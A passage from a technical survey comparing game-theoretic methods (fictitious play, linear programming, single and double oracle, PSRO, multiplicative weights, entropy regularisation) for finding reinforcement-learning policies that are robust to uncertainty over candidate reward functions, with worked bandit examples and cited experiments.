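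A warm start can slow learning when the best response changes abruptly. Suppose the policy pulls arm A with probability 0.99 and the average prior's weight on r1 has just fallen to 0.24. Arm B is now better by 0.04, so the learner should switch to it completely. But if a logistic function of one parameter sets the probability of A, the slope of the return with respect to that parameter is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5, and the learner may hardly move.

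Successor features extend the idea of rescoring from transitions to whole policies. In the simplest version, a network estimates a policy's future return from each state and action under each of the k candidate rewards. Weighting the k estimates by a prior gives the policy's value under that prior, with no further training. With several stored policies, the agent can compare each action's value under all of them and take the action with the highest value. If the estimates are exact, this combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one, which makes it a good starting point for training.

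In the two-arm example, the estimates are (3, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and they give the exact best response to every prior. In longer tasks, the combined policy may be suboptimal because the estimates assume the agent follows one of the old policies from the next step on.

### One network for every prior

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game in which one player sets the reward and the other sets the policy. The policy player can solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each new reward or make only a small update, which the paper treats as the ideal. Eysenbach and colleagues make small updates in their Algorithm 3, the version used in their minimax experiments.

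Small updates create a difficulty, because the reward keeps changing before the network has learned it. Eysenbach and colleagues solve this by giving the network the prior as an extra input. The policy becomes πθ(a | s, q), where θ stands for the network's parameters, and a given prior always goes with the same average reward. They adapt the idea from universal value functions, which take a goal as an input alongside the state and so estimate values for many goals with one network. Each pass through the loop has five steps:

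1. Run the policy with the current prior qt as its input, and store the transitions.
2. Sample stored transitions, and draw K reward functions from qt.
3. Score the transitions with the average of those K rewards.
4. Update the network, still with qt as its input, to increase that reward.
5. Choose qt+1, the prior under which the current policy πθ(· | ·, qt) does worst.

At the end, the algorithm averages all the priors into q̄ and returns the policy πθ(· | ·, q̄). It trains the policy with TD3, an off-policy method for continuous actions such as steering angles. TD3 can reuse transitions from earlier priors, so the whole procedure could require about as much training as one long run instead of a hundred.

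But this is no longer fictitious play, because in step 4 the policy player trains on the latest prior, and in step 5 the prior player responds to the latest policy. The algorithm averages the priors only for its output, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply.

With exact responses, the shortcut goes through the familiar cycle of A, r2, B, r1 in the two-arm example, and its average prior tends to (1/2, 1/2) instead of the least favourable (1/4, 3/4). Under (1/2, 1/2), arm A has an average reward of 1.5 and arm B only 0.5, so the final policy pulls A and guarantees 0. The designer would also estimate the value of the game at 1.5 when it is 0.75. The full version, Algorithm 2, can also return a single arm in this example, but its average prior converges to the least favourable one.

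A second problem comes from step 5, where the worst prior is a single candidate, apart from ties. After the first pass, the network therefore trains only on priors that contain a single reward function, and drawing K rewards from such a prior gives the same reward K times. The final input q̄ is usually a mixture, which the network has never trained on. What it does there depends on how it happens to interpolate. (The program behind the experiments may differ from the printed pseudocode.)

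Both problems have simple fixes. The policy player should train with the running average prior as its input, and the prior player should respond to the running averages of the k returns. Because the network takes the prior as input, the designer can also rebuild the mixture of past policies from the final network and a list of past average priors. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one of these priors and feeds it to the network. With 18 candidates, storing each past policy takes 18 numbers instead of a whole network. The designer would have to measure the mixture's returns again, since the final network may respond to an old prior differently than the network did at the time.

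Drawing a prior also restores randomness. TD3 trains a deterministic policy, so for any one prior the network would always pull A or always pull B.

Another option is to train on randomly drawn priors, which rescoring allows without new environment steps. The network would then approximate a best response to every prior, and the designer could look for the least favourable one without further training. *ApproxED* (2023) uses learned best-response functions to find equilibria in continuous games, and reports better results than earlier methods. But with many candidates, random priors miss most of the useful cases. The early rounds of fictitious play often produce priors that put more than half the probability on one candidate, whereas a prior drawn uniformly over 18 candidates does this only about once in 7,300 draws.

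### The navigation experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested their methods on a point that moves freely in the plane and on a car that can't slide sideways. Both tasks use the same nine zones and 18 candidate rewards.

The first test compared two ways of finding the Bayes-optimal policy under a uniform prior over the nine penalties. One trained on the average reward, which subtracts about 1.1 for each step in any one zone. The other, domain randomisation, drew one of the nine rewards for each episode. Both methods reached the maximum possible return with the point, but neither reliably got the car to the goal. Training on the average reward was slightly faster on both tasks, which Eysenbach and colleagues attribute to its lower variance.

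The experiments compared Algorithm 3 with iterated best response for computing the minimax policy. With the point, Algorithm 3 quickly maximised the worst-case return, while iterated best response cycled. Both methods failed with the car.

Algorithm 3 fails with two arms but worked with the point, probably because the navigation task needs a much less precise prior. Let pi be the prior's probability of a penalty in zone i and bi its probability of a bonus there. A step in the zone then lowers the reward by 10(pi − bi) on average. If some route avoids every zone and time is not short, that route is optimal whenever pi > bi in every zone, whatever the exact probabilities. A policy that responds only to the latest penalty may swerve out of one zone into another, but the prior averaged over many such rounds can penalise every zone. So averaging only the output prior can be enough here, and no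 randomising is needed.

The learned prior concentrates its penalties in the corner and centre zones, which fits this reading. Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as a barricade that keeps the policy out of harmful areas. If the zones form a three-by-three grid, the straight line from start to goal runs through two corners and the centre, so penalties there discourage the policy from taking that route. The prior's exact shape tells us little, though, because the prior player's choice is arbitrary once the policy avoids every zone.

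Eysenbach and colleagues say that the minimax failure with the car was expected, because the Bayes-optimal return is an upper bound on the minimax return. That bound holds only for the best possible policies, not for trained ones. When a learner fails under the average reward, its return is only a lower bound on the best return. The car result is more likely a failure of reinforcement learning than of the game, and it is little evidence for or against fictitious play. The success with the point is also hard to attribute to any one ingredient, because no experiment kept the prior as an input while dropping the average.

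### A density model as the adversary

Lee and colleagues give better evidence on averaging, from a related game. They want a policy that explores, which they define as visiting states in proportions that match a target distribution p*, usually a uniform one. The adversary is a density model q(s), an estimate of how often the policy visits each state. The policy player maximises, and the density player minimises, the expected value of

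log p*(s) − log q(s).

A state earns a high reward if the density model assigns it a low density. The density player's best response to the average policy is to fit the model to all the states that past policies have visited, which the replay buffer already holds. In theory, each player plays a best response to the other's historical average, and the algorithm returns all the past policies, from which the agent draws one per episode. So this paper, which shares several authors with the one on unknown rewards, returns the average policy without training one more best response.

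In a small gridworld, Lee and colleagues could compute every step exactly. Without historical averaging, the policy kept switching between the two halves of the world, because the density model moved its probability to whichever half the policy had just visited. With averaging, the visits became uniform.

Lee and colleagues also tested their method without averaging on the robot-arm task, where the agent had to find an unknown goal after training. The method took more episodes to find goals without averaging and did about as well as the next best exploration method, which suggests that averaging accounted for most of its advantage. Training a mixture of several policies side by side also helped, though less when the method already used averaging. They conclude that efficient exploration needs one or the other, but perhaps not both. The comparison used four random seeds.

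The experiments take one shortcut by replacing the average of the past density models with the latest one. This is safer than it sounds because the latest model is fitted to the behavior of all past policies, so in round m, one new policy shifts it by only about one part in m.

### Dropping one average from the reward game

The same shortcut would not be safe with a list of candidate rewards. Even when the prior player responds to the average policy, its latest choice is a single candidate, so that choice can jump from one extreme to another. The table gives the average policy's long-run worst-case return when both players respond exactly and break ties consistently.

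| Policy player responds to | Prior player responds to | Two-arm example | 21-armed bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest prior | Latest policy | 0.50 | −200 |
| Latest prior | Average policy | 0.75 | −200 |
| Average prior | Latest policy | 0.25 | −110 |
| Average prior | Average policy | 0.75 | −100 |

Only full fictitious play reaches the minimax value in both games. In the bandit, a policy player that trains on the latest prior always faces either goal 0 or goal 20, so it alternates between those two arms and never tries arm 10. In the two-arm example, a prior player that responds to the latest policy picks r1 after every B and r2 after every A. Its average settles at the right prior, but only because the policy player pulls A three quarters of the time instead of the correct one quarter.

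Recent deep-learning systems differ in what they average. Karthikeyan and Pant keep a pool of past best responses and sample opponents from it, as the theory requires. *UACER* (2025) alternates between a controller and its adversary, as Pinto and colleagues did, and addresses the resulting instability by combining several value estimates instead of averaging over past opponents.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a minimax game. In each round, the reward model trains on all the human judgements collected so far, and the policy then maximises the reward that the current model predicts. The policy is the adversary because it finds behaviour that the model overrates. This resembles the shortcut of Lee and colleagues, because the latest model reflects the whole history. Other work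 on language models handles uncertain rewards without such a game, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists ensembles of reward models, as well as objectives that use a pessimistic reward estimate.

### One search tree for all the rounds

Planning can keep both averages without solving the problem afresh in every round. In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) present RAMCP, an algorithm for an agent unsure of the dynamics instead of the reward. The agent has a finite list of possible models and a prior belief over them. An adversary may shift that belief within set limits, and the agent's policy may depend on everything it has seen in the episode.

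The standard approach would run a new search in every round for the best policy against the adversary's average belief. Sharma and colleagues call this impractical. The searches would also have to grow longer, because the convergence theorem requires their errors to shrink to zero.

RAMCP builds a single search tree and adds to it each round. It simulates every model once from the starting state and weights the results by the adversary's latest belief. The accumulated weights at each branch give the transition probabilities under the adversary's average belief. For the policy's side of the averaging, RAMCP keeps a running average of the returns. In the paper's small bandit problem, the adversary's latest choice could switch rapidly from round to round while the average of its choices settled.

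The method has two versions. RAMCP-F recalculates the values in the whole tree each round, and Sharma and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy. RAMCP-I is faster because it updates the values as it goes. They have no such proof for RAMCP-I, because the adversary keeps changing the distribution that the estimates refer to, but its results on the bandit matched those of RAMCP-F.

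The larger test simulated a patient with 20 levels of health, three treatments and 15 possible patterns of response. RAMCP-I ran for 12,500 rounds and looked four treatments ahead. Trying every sequence of treatments takes at most 120 simulated transitions for each response pattern, or 1,800 per round, so the full run took at most 22.5 million transitions. A hundred rounds of deep reinforcement learning would take more than four times as many transitions, even though RAMCP-I ran for 125 times as many rounds.

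The saving depends on the short horizon. Looking ten treatments ahead would take up to 88,572 transitions per model in each round, or about 1.3 million for all 15. In the reward game, one simulation could work for every candidate because they share the same dynamics, but the number of action sequences would still grow exponentially with the horizon.

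## Do linear programming, double oracle and no-regret methods do better?

Fictitious play is slow to find the right proportions in which to mix policies. In the two-arm example, it has trained both arms by round 2, and every later training run only adjusts how often the mixture draws each one. Once the two arms' returns are known, linear programming can compute the right proportions in one step. It can be applied to the whole game or only to the policies found so far. No-regret methods keep the plain average of past policies but let the prior change gradually, which gives a bound on the number of rounds that depends on the number of candidate rewards, not the number of policies.

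### The whole game as one linear program

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the occupancy measure d, with one entry for each state-action pair, and a number z, the guaranteed return. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The program is to maximise z subject to

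- z ≤ the sum over (s, a) of d(s, a) ri(s, a), for every candidate i
- the sum over a of d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ × the sum over (s′, a′) of P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′), for every state s
- d(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state-action pair.

The first condition keeps z at or below the policy's return under every candidate reward, so the largest possible z is the value of the game. The last two conditions describe the polytope of possible occupancy measures. McMahan and colleagues give the same program with costs in place of rewards.

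In the two-arm example, the linear program maximises z subject to z ≤ 3d(A), z ≤ d(B) and d(A) + d(B) = 1. The solution is d(A) = 1/4 and z = 3/4. Solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much that constraint limits z. The multipliers on the k reward constraints form the least favourable prior, here 1/4 and 3/4. Normalising d in each state gives a single minimax policy, so the designer doesn't have to store a mixture or decide which policy to return.

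The linear program is practical when the designer can list all the states and has a table of transition probabilities. A grid of 135 by 113 cells with 16 moves per cell has 244,080 state-action pairs, and each candidate reward adds a constraint with up to that many entries. A state described by ten features with ten values each has ten billion possible settings, far too many for the program. McMahan (2006) reports in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* that solving the program directly was too slow at realistic sizes, even with the best commercial software.

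But some tasks in this literature are small enough to solve with a linear program. Eysenbach and colleagues steer a point across a plane, and the state is just the point's position, so a grid of 100 by 100 cells with eight directions of movement would have 80,000 state-action pairs. Solving the linear program would give a nearly exact minimax return to compare with the learned policy's.

### Solving the game for the policies found so far

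When the full program is too large, McMahan and colleagues solve a small one in every round. Their single oracle algorithm needs only a procedure (the oracle) that finds a best policy for a given prior. It starts from some prior, such as the uniform one, and repeats three steps:

1. Find a Bayes-optimal policy for the current prior and add it to the store.
2. Compute the new policy's return under each of the k candidates.
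3. Find the prior that is least favourable for the stored policies, and make it the current prior.

Step 3 is the linear program that minimises θ over priors q, subject to

θ ≥ q1 J(πj, r1) + ... + qk J(πj, rk), for every stored policy πj.

The linear program has only k + 1 unknowns, whatever the size of the task. Its multipliers are the weights of the stored policies in the mixture with the best worst-case return, and θ is that return. Fictitious play can use the same program at the end to trim its pool of policies. The single oracle algorithm instead solves it in every round and trains the next policy against the result rather than against the historical average.

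The stopping test is the same as before, with θ as the floor.

In the two-arm example, training against the uniform prior produces arm A. The least favourable prior for A alone puts all its probability on r2, and training against that prior produces arm B. With both arms stored, the linear program returns the exact minimax mixture and least favourable prior. A third training run confirms that no policy earns more than 3/4 against that prior.

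The 21-armed bandit takes longer. The first arm is 14, and its worst goal is 0, so the second arm is 0. The least favourable prior against those two arms puts 0.65 on goal 0 and 0.35 on goal 20. The mean goal is 7, so the third arm is 7. The next prior puts 0.475 on goal 0, so the mean goal is 10.5 and arms 10 and 11 tie. If the learner picks arm 10, the algorithm has the minimax policy after four training runs. If the learner picks arm 11, the next two arms are 9 and 10, and the algorithm needs six runs.

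Ties slow the single oracle algorithm much less than they slow fictitious play. In the ten-arm game where each arm gives a reward of 1 under its own candidate and 0 under the rest, Daskalakis and Pan's tie-breaking makes fictitious play extremely slow. The single oracle algorithm finds a new arm in every round however ties are broken, because the least favourable prior puts no weight on the candidates of arms already in the store, so it reaches the exact solution after ten runs. But its floor stays at 0 until the tenth run, so a designer who stops early has no guarantee above 0.

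The double oracle algorithm applies the same idea to the prior player. It keeps a list of reward functions as well as a list of policies, each starting with one entry. In every round it solves the game restricted to the two lists. It then searches each player's full set of choices for a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and adds both responses to the lists.

This helps when the reward set is too large to write down. McMahan and colleagues give the example of an opponent who places two sensors among 100 locations. If being visible to both sensors is penalized no more than being visible to one, every pair of locations gives a different cost function, 4,950 in all. With 18 candidate rewards and learned policies, the second list saves almost nothing, because one batch of episodes gives a policy's return under all 18.

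### Path planning against hidden sensors

McMahan and colleagues tested both algorithms on a map of a university hall set up with overturned tables and boxes for robot laser tag. The robot moves from a fixed start to a goal, choosing among 16 compass directions in each cell, and the opponent chooses where to put a sensor. Moving through a cell costs about 1, and being in a sensor's view adds between 10 and 20, depending on the distance. The policy oracle was Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, and the prior player checked every sensor placement.

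| Problem | Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 | 10.2 | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 | 15 |

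On problem E, the linear program took almost two and a half hours and double oracle took 18 seconds, a factor of 476. Part of that gap arose because the computer had 512 megabytes of memory and ran short on problems C, D and E. On A and B, double oracle was 12 to 30 times faster, which is probably a better measure of the method itself. The times also leave out the overhead of the two oracle algorithms' calls to the linear programming software.

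The number of rounds double oracle needs hardly depends on the size of the map. With 32 placements, it needed 15 rounds on 2,430 cells, 14 on 15,255 and 15 on 60,794. It needed more rounds with more placements, up to 47 for the 328 placements in problem B. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, where the state space is huge but the list of candidates is short.

Computing the robot's best responses took at least 90% of the running time, although Dijkstra's algorithm needed well under a second for each on problem E. If each best response were a training run of a million environment steps, the 30 rounds would take 30 million steps. Double oracle also beat single oracle on all seven problems. McMahan and colleagues attribute this to its preference for mixtures of few strategies, which matters because storing 32 cost functions took about 236 megabytes on the largest maps. They did not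 compare either algorithm with fictitious play.

*Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) later applied double oracle to the same kind of game in classical planning, where an agent needs a sequence of actions to reach a goal and an opponent picks the action costs from a finite list. A payoff table with a row for each plan would be too large even on a small grid. There are 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid, and about 35 billion on a 20-by-20 one. In one of the paper's examples, a ranger patrols a park to find a poacher's snare, and the solution needs only four routes, drawn with probabilities 0.416, 0.25, 0.166 and 0.166. The method solved most games in which existing planners could solve the underlying task for a single cost function.

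### How slow double oracle can be

McMahan and colleagues prove that double oracle stops at an equilibrium, but their proof relies only on the fact that it must eventually run out of strategies to add. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that it can add nearly all of them before it stops.

Their main example is a game in which two players each name a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. At equilibrium both players name n − 1. But if the highest number in either list is M, neither player gains by responding with more than M + 1, so the highest number rises by at most one each round. Zhang and Sandholm have the players name their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, so the game needs only a few states per digit, and 20 digits give more than a million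 numbers. From a random start, double oracle needs a number of rounds proportional to n, even to find an approximate solution. No rule for breaking ties between best responses helps, because no such ties arise.

This result matters less when the list of candidate rewards is short. Both players in the number game have exponentially many choices, but the prior player in the reward game has only k. For a bandit with 18 arms and 18 candidate rewards whose payoffs match the number game, double oracle needs at most about 18 rounds. Slower reward games could still exist, but the exponential examples are not evidence of them.

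Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. Theory does not yet fully explain this speed. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) says that bounding the number of rounds is challenging in general games, but proves that a variant with extra exploration can be quick when the equilibrium mixes few strategies. The bound falls to four rounds when the equilibrium needs only one strategy.

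### Double oracle with learned policies

Deep reinforcement learning can replace the exact oracle. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls the general scheme policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO keeps a growing population of policies for each player and a table of their scores against each other. A rule called the meta-strategy solver turns the table into a probability distribution over each population. Each player then trains a new policy against the other's distribution and adds that policy to its own population.

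Fictitious play and double oracle differ only in how they weight past policies. Fictitious play weights them all equally, iterated best response puts all the weight on the latest one, and double oracle uses the equilibrium of the payoff table. This table is small in the reward game because each policy needs only k numbers, one per candidate. A hundred policies and 18 candidates make 1,800 entries.

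Lanctot and colleagues criticise both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play ignores how good the stored policies are, so it can keep producing the same responses, as it does with arm B. Double oracle trains only against equilibrium mixtures, so its policies may do badly against opponents that no equilibrium uses. Their own solvers therefore give every stored policy a minimum probability. The objection to double oracle matters less in the reward game, where the designer can measure every policy under all k candidates and would notice a weakness under any of them.

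Learned policies can also cause an oracle method to stall. If a training run fails to find an improvement, the linear program can return the same prior, and the next run then trains on the same reward. The designer has to notice this and restart training from a different random seed. In fictitious play, the average prior usually changes even after a failed run.

The linear program also tends to give more weight to policies whose returns the designer has overestimated. In fictitious play a hundred policies share the weight equally, so 14 evaluation episodes each are enough for the example budget in the previous section. An oracle method may put most of the weight on two or three policies, and each of those then needs about the full 1,316 episodes. At 100 steps each, these episodes add about 13% to a training run of a million steps. The designer can save computation by using fewer episodes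 during the loop and measuring the final mixture again with fresh ones.

### Letting the prior move gradually

Suppose the designer wants a guarantee on the number of rounds. The prior player can use multiplicative weights, a standard method from online learning, and the policy player can best-respond to the current prior. Let R be the range of returns, from the lowest that any policy earns under any candidate to the highest. The prior starts out uniform, and after each round the prior player multiplies each probability qi by

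exp(−η J(πt, ri)/R)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Candidates under which the latest policy did well lose probability to those under which it did badly. The step size η controls how fast this happens. At the end, the designer returns the average policy.

In the two-arm example, R is 3. Each pull of A lowers log(q1/q2) by η, and each pull of B raises it by η/3. The policy player pulls A when q1 is above 1/4 and B when it is below, which keeps q1 near 1/4. The raises and reductions balance only if the player pulls B three times for every pull of A, which is the minimax mixture.

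The bound follows in two steps. The first limits the prior player's regret, meaning how much lower the average return would have been if the prior player had stuck to the single best candidate in hindsight. Rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, let Li be the policies' total rescaled return under candidate i over T rounds, and let L be their total under the priors actually used. Before rescaling, the weight of candidate i is exp(−ηLi). The k weights add up to k at the start and to at least exp(−η min Li) at the end. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies their sum by at most exp(−η × (that round's return under the prior) + η²/8). Putting these together and taking logarithms gives

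L − min Li ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln k/T), where it equals √(T ln k/2). Dinh, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary*, state the regret bound in this form. In the original units, and per round, it says that

the average of U(πt, qt) − W(π̄T) ≤ R√(ln k/(2T)).

The second step uses the best responses. In every round, πt earns at least as much under qt as any fixed policy π does. Averaging over the rounds, the policies earned at least U(π, q̄T) for every π, and therefore at least V(q̄T). Hence

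V(q̄T) − W(π̄T) ≤ R√(ln k/(2T)).

The left-hand side is the equilibrium gap. With 18 candidates, a gap of 5% of the range takes ln 18/(2 × 0.05²), or about 580 rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of policies, so it is the same for a table with ten states and a network with a million parameters. A million candidates would take about 2,760 rounds at the same gap, while a gap of 1% with 18 candidates takes about 14,450.

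If each policy falls short of the best response by at most ε, the gap is at most R√(ln k/(2T)) + ε. So the errors from using a fixed amount of training per round don't accumulate as the number of rounds grows. Fictitious play has no comparable guarantee for arbitrary errors that never shrink.

At a million environment steps per round, 580 rounds would take 580 million steps. The 580 rounds are a worst-case figure, and the actual gap can be much smaller. In the two-arm example, the method pulls A 29 times in 100 rounds and the average policy guarantees 0.71. The gap is 0.04, against a bound of 0.18. Simultaneous fictitious play has a gap of 0.131 after 99 rounds, and the alternating version has a gap of 0.010. The designer can measure the gap as the loop runs and stop early, although the best step size depends on the planned number of rounds.

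In this method the policy player trains on the latest prior. This works because the prior changes gradually, but it fails in the 21-armed bandit when the prior player jumps between single candidates. With 18 candidates and 580 planned rounds, η is about 0.2, so the odds between two candidates change by at most about 22% in a round. In the bandit, the prior therefore passes through mixtures of goals 0 and 20, and the policy player finds the arms in between.

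### Apprenticeship learning and convex decision processes

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire described the method in 1999 for matrix games too large to solve directly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire applied it to a program that learns by watching an expert whose reward function is unknown. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and look for the policy that beats the expert by as much as possible under the worst weights. Earlier work by Abbeel and Ng tried to match the expert's average features, which makes the learner perform about as well as the expert, even when the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire's learner can do better than a poor expert if some policy has higher totals on every feature.

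Syed and Schapire also cover the case with no expert by setting the expert's feature totals to zero. This gives exactly the game between a policy and a reward prior, with each feature as a candidate reward. Their bound has the same form as the one above but looser constants, and for 18 features and a gap of 5% it gives about 11,700 rounds. To account for errors in a real implementation, the bound includes the policy's shortfall once and the error in its measured feature totals twice.

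They return the mixture of all the policies, as the bound requires. They add that if the designer wants a single policy, at least one in the mixture must meet the guarantee. This is true for any given reward function, but the designer can't tell which policy meets it without knowing the reward. In the two-arm example, arm A meets the guarantee under r1 and arm B under r2, but neither meets it under both.

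The number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's algorithm grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) points out that methods of this type need at least on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reach a gap of ε. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes the two algorithms as mirror images. The policy player best-responds in Syed and Schapire's, and the player who sets the costs best-responds in Abbeel and Ng's.

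*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* puts such methods into one framework. It covers any task whose objective is a convex function of the occupancy measure, including exploration, imitation and constrained tasks. Each task becomes a game between a policy player and an adversary that chooses the cost, and the average policy's distance from the optimum is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. A policy player that best-responds has no regret, so the bound reduces to the adversary's average regret.

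In fictitious play, the prior player picks the candidate reward under which the average policy does worst, a rule known in online learning as follow the leader. This rule has low regret under some conditions, such as when the objective is suitably curved. Those conditions fail in the reward game because the return is linear in the prior, which is why the prior can jump from one candidate to another.

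Training time per round matters as well as the number of rounds. Suppose the policy player solves round t to within 1/√t of optimal, so that its errors shrink as fast as the adversary's regret. The paper's bound on total samples then grows like 1/ε⁴. Halving the gap ε takes four times as many rounds, and the final rounds need four times as many samples each, so the total rises sixteenfold.

### Small steps on both sides

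Because the framework only needs low regret, the policy player can skip the full training run and make a small update in each round. Dinh and colleagues analyse one such method, which runs multiplicative weights over the actions in every state. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and long-run average returns, the gap after T rounds is at most

√(ln k/(2T)) + 3τ√(ln |A|/(2T)),

where |A| is the number of actions and τ measures how long the process takes to forget its starting state. With 18 candidates, four actions and τ = 10, a gap of 0.05 takes about 274,000 rounds. That is nearly 500 times as many as with best responses, but each round needs only the values of the current policy's actions, and no training run. The method does need those values in every state, so the guarantee covers tasks that fit in a table. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists methods with regret of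 order √T for tables and for linear decision processes, a class with a simple known structure. None of these results covers neural networks in general.

Dinh and colleagues study an adversary that adapts to the agent while both are acting. No algorithm can do well against every such adversary. For example, an adversary could impose the highest loss forever unless the agent's first action was the right one. Dinh and colleagues therefore assume that the adversary also follows a no-regret rule. A designer who computes both sides of the game in a simulator can satisfy this assumption by choosing such a rule for the adversary.

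They also give a method whose latest policy converges, so the agent doesn't have to average its policies. But the agent must know its equilibrium policy in advance, so the method can't be used to find one.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Online double oracle combines the two approaches by running multiplicative weights over a population that grows with new best responses. Its gap shrinks in proportion to √(m ln m/T), where m is the larger player's final population. For m = 18 this expression is about four times as large as the one for a fixed list of 18 candidates, so the combination is useful mainly when nobody can list the candidates. A newly added strategy has no weight yet. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, give it the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start, which they can compute from its return against the opponent's average.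 On matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, a version that also discounts old rounds could get substantially closer to equilibrium than online double oracle in the same number of rounds.

The choice among these schemes may not matter much in deep reinforcement learning. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared deep learning methods on five large games in which they could compute exploitability exactly. In more than 7,000 training runs, methods derived from fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation did not outperform generic policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps.

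These were games with hidden information, like poker, where both players have to learn complicated strategies. In the reward game, the prior player's strategy can be calculated exactly with almost no compute, so the result may not apply here. But it is a reason to test a single long run of small policy updates, with multiplicative weights for the prior, before doing dozens of full training runs.

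*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses multiplicative weights to focus learning on the reward functions whose values are most uncertain, rather than those under which the learner does worst. It raises a reward function's weight when the upper and lower estimates of its value are far apart.

None of these comparisons tests the methods with learned policies on a list of candidate rewards. For a short list, the single oracle algorithm looks like the best first choice, because it uses the same training runs as fictitious play and combines their results better. Multiplicative weights is the safer choice when training is unreliable, since its bound allows for persistent errors.

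| Method | What it needs | What it stores | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Dynamics as a table and a state space small enough to list | One occupancy measure | An exact minimax policy and least favourable prior |
| Fictitious play | A best response to the average prior in each round | All past policies and k average returns | The gap goes to zero, but no single rate holds for all games |
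| Single oracle | A best response in each round and a list of k candidates | The policies found and their k returns; the final mixture needs at most k policies | An exact solution after finitely many rounds, with no useful limit on how many |
| Double oracle | Best responses for both players, but no list of candidates | The policies and reward functions found so far | The same, with exponentially many rounds in some games |
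| PSRO | Learned responses and a rule for weighting the population | All networks and a table of their returns | Depends on the rule and on the quality of training |
| Multiplicative weights against a best-responding policy | A best response to the current prior and a list of k candidates | All past policies and k weights | A gap of at most R√(ln k/(2T)) plus the average training error |
| Multiplicative weights on both sides | The values of all actions in all states | Action weights for every state and the average occupancy measure | A gap proportional to 1/√T, for tasks that fit in a table |

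## Can entropy regularisation replace the adversary?

Unlike fictitious play and its rivals, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning needs no representation of the adversary, such as a prior or a list of constraints. It trains a single policy on a single reward function, with a bonus for acting unpredictably. Eysenbach and Levine proved that the resulting policy is a minimax policy for a particular set of reward functions. If that set were the designer's own, one training run could replace the whole fictitious-play loop.

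### The objective

The bonus is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in each state it visits:

H(π(· | s)) = − the sum over a of π(a | s) log π(a | s).

With natural logarithms, this is 0 for a deterministic choice and log n for an even spread over n actions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

J(π, r) + α × (the expected total of H(π(· | s)) over the episode).

The temperature α sets how much reward the designer will give up for randomness. In a bandit, the optimal policy pulls arm a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α).

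Eysenbach and Levine's example has two arms with rewards 2 and 1. At α = 1, the optimal policy pulls the first arm with probability e²/(e² + e), about 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27. Its expected reward is 1.73 and its entropy is 0.58, so the objective is 2.31.

### Entropy as a worst case

Let q be any other policy, and average −log q(a) over the actions that π takes in some state. The average is

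the sum over a of π(a) × (−log q(a)) = H(π) + the sum over a of π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)).

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from q, which is never negative and is zero only when q = π. So an adversary that chooses q to make the average as small as possible will choose q = π, and the average is then exactly the entropy. In a longer task, the adversary can do this separately in every state. Adding the expected return to both sides gives, for α = 1,

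J(π, r) + (expected total entropy) = min over q of J(π, r − log q).

The entropy-regularised objective is therefore the policy's worst-case return over the rewards r(s, a) − log q(a | s), where q ranges over all policies. Eysenbach and Levine call these rewards the robust set. For a general temperature α, the term log q becomes α log q.

In the two-armed example, the worst reward for the optimal policy is 2 − log 0.73 = 2.31 for the first arm and 1 − log 0.27 = 2.31 for the second. Both arms have the same reward, so the policy player can't gain by changing the mixture. Always pulling the first arm would guarantee only 2, and pulling each arm half the time would guarantee 2.19.

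### Which rewards the guarantee covers

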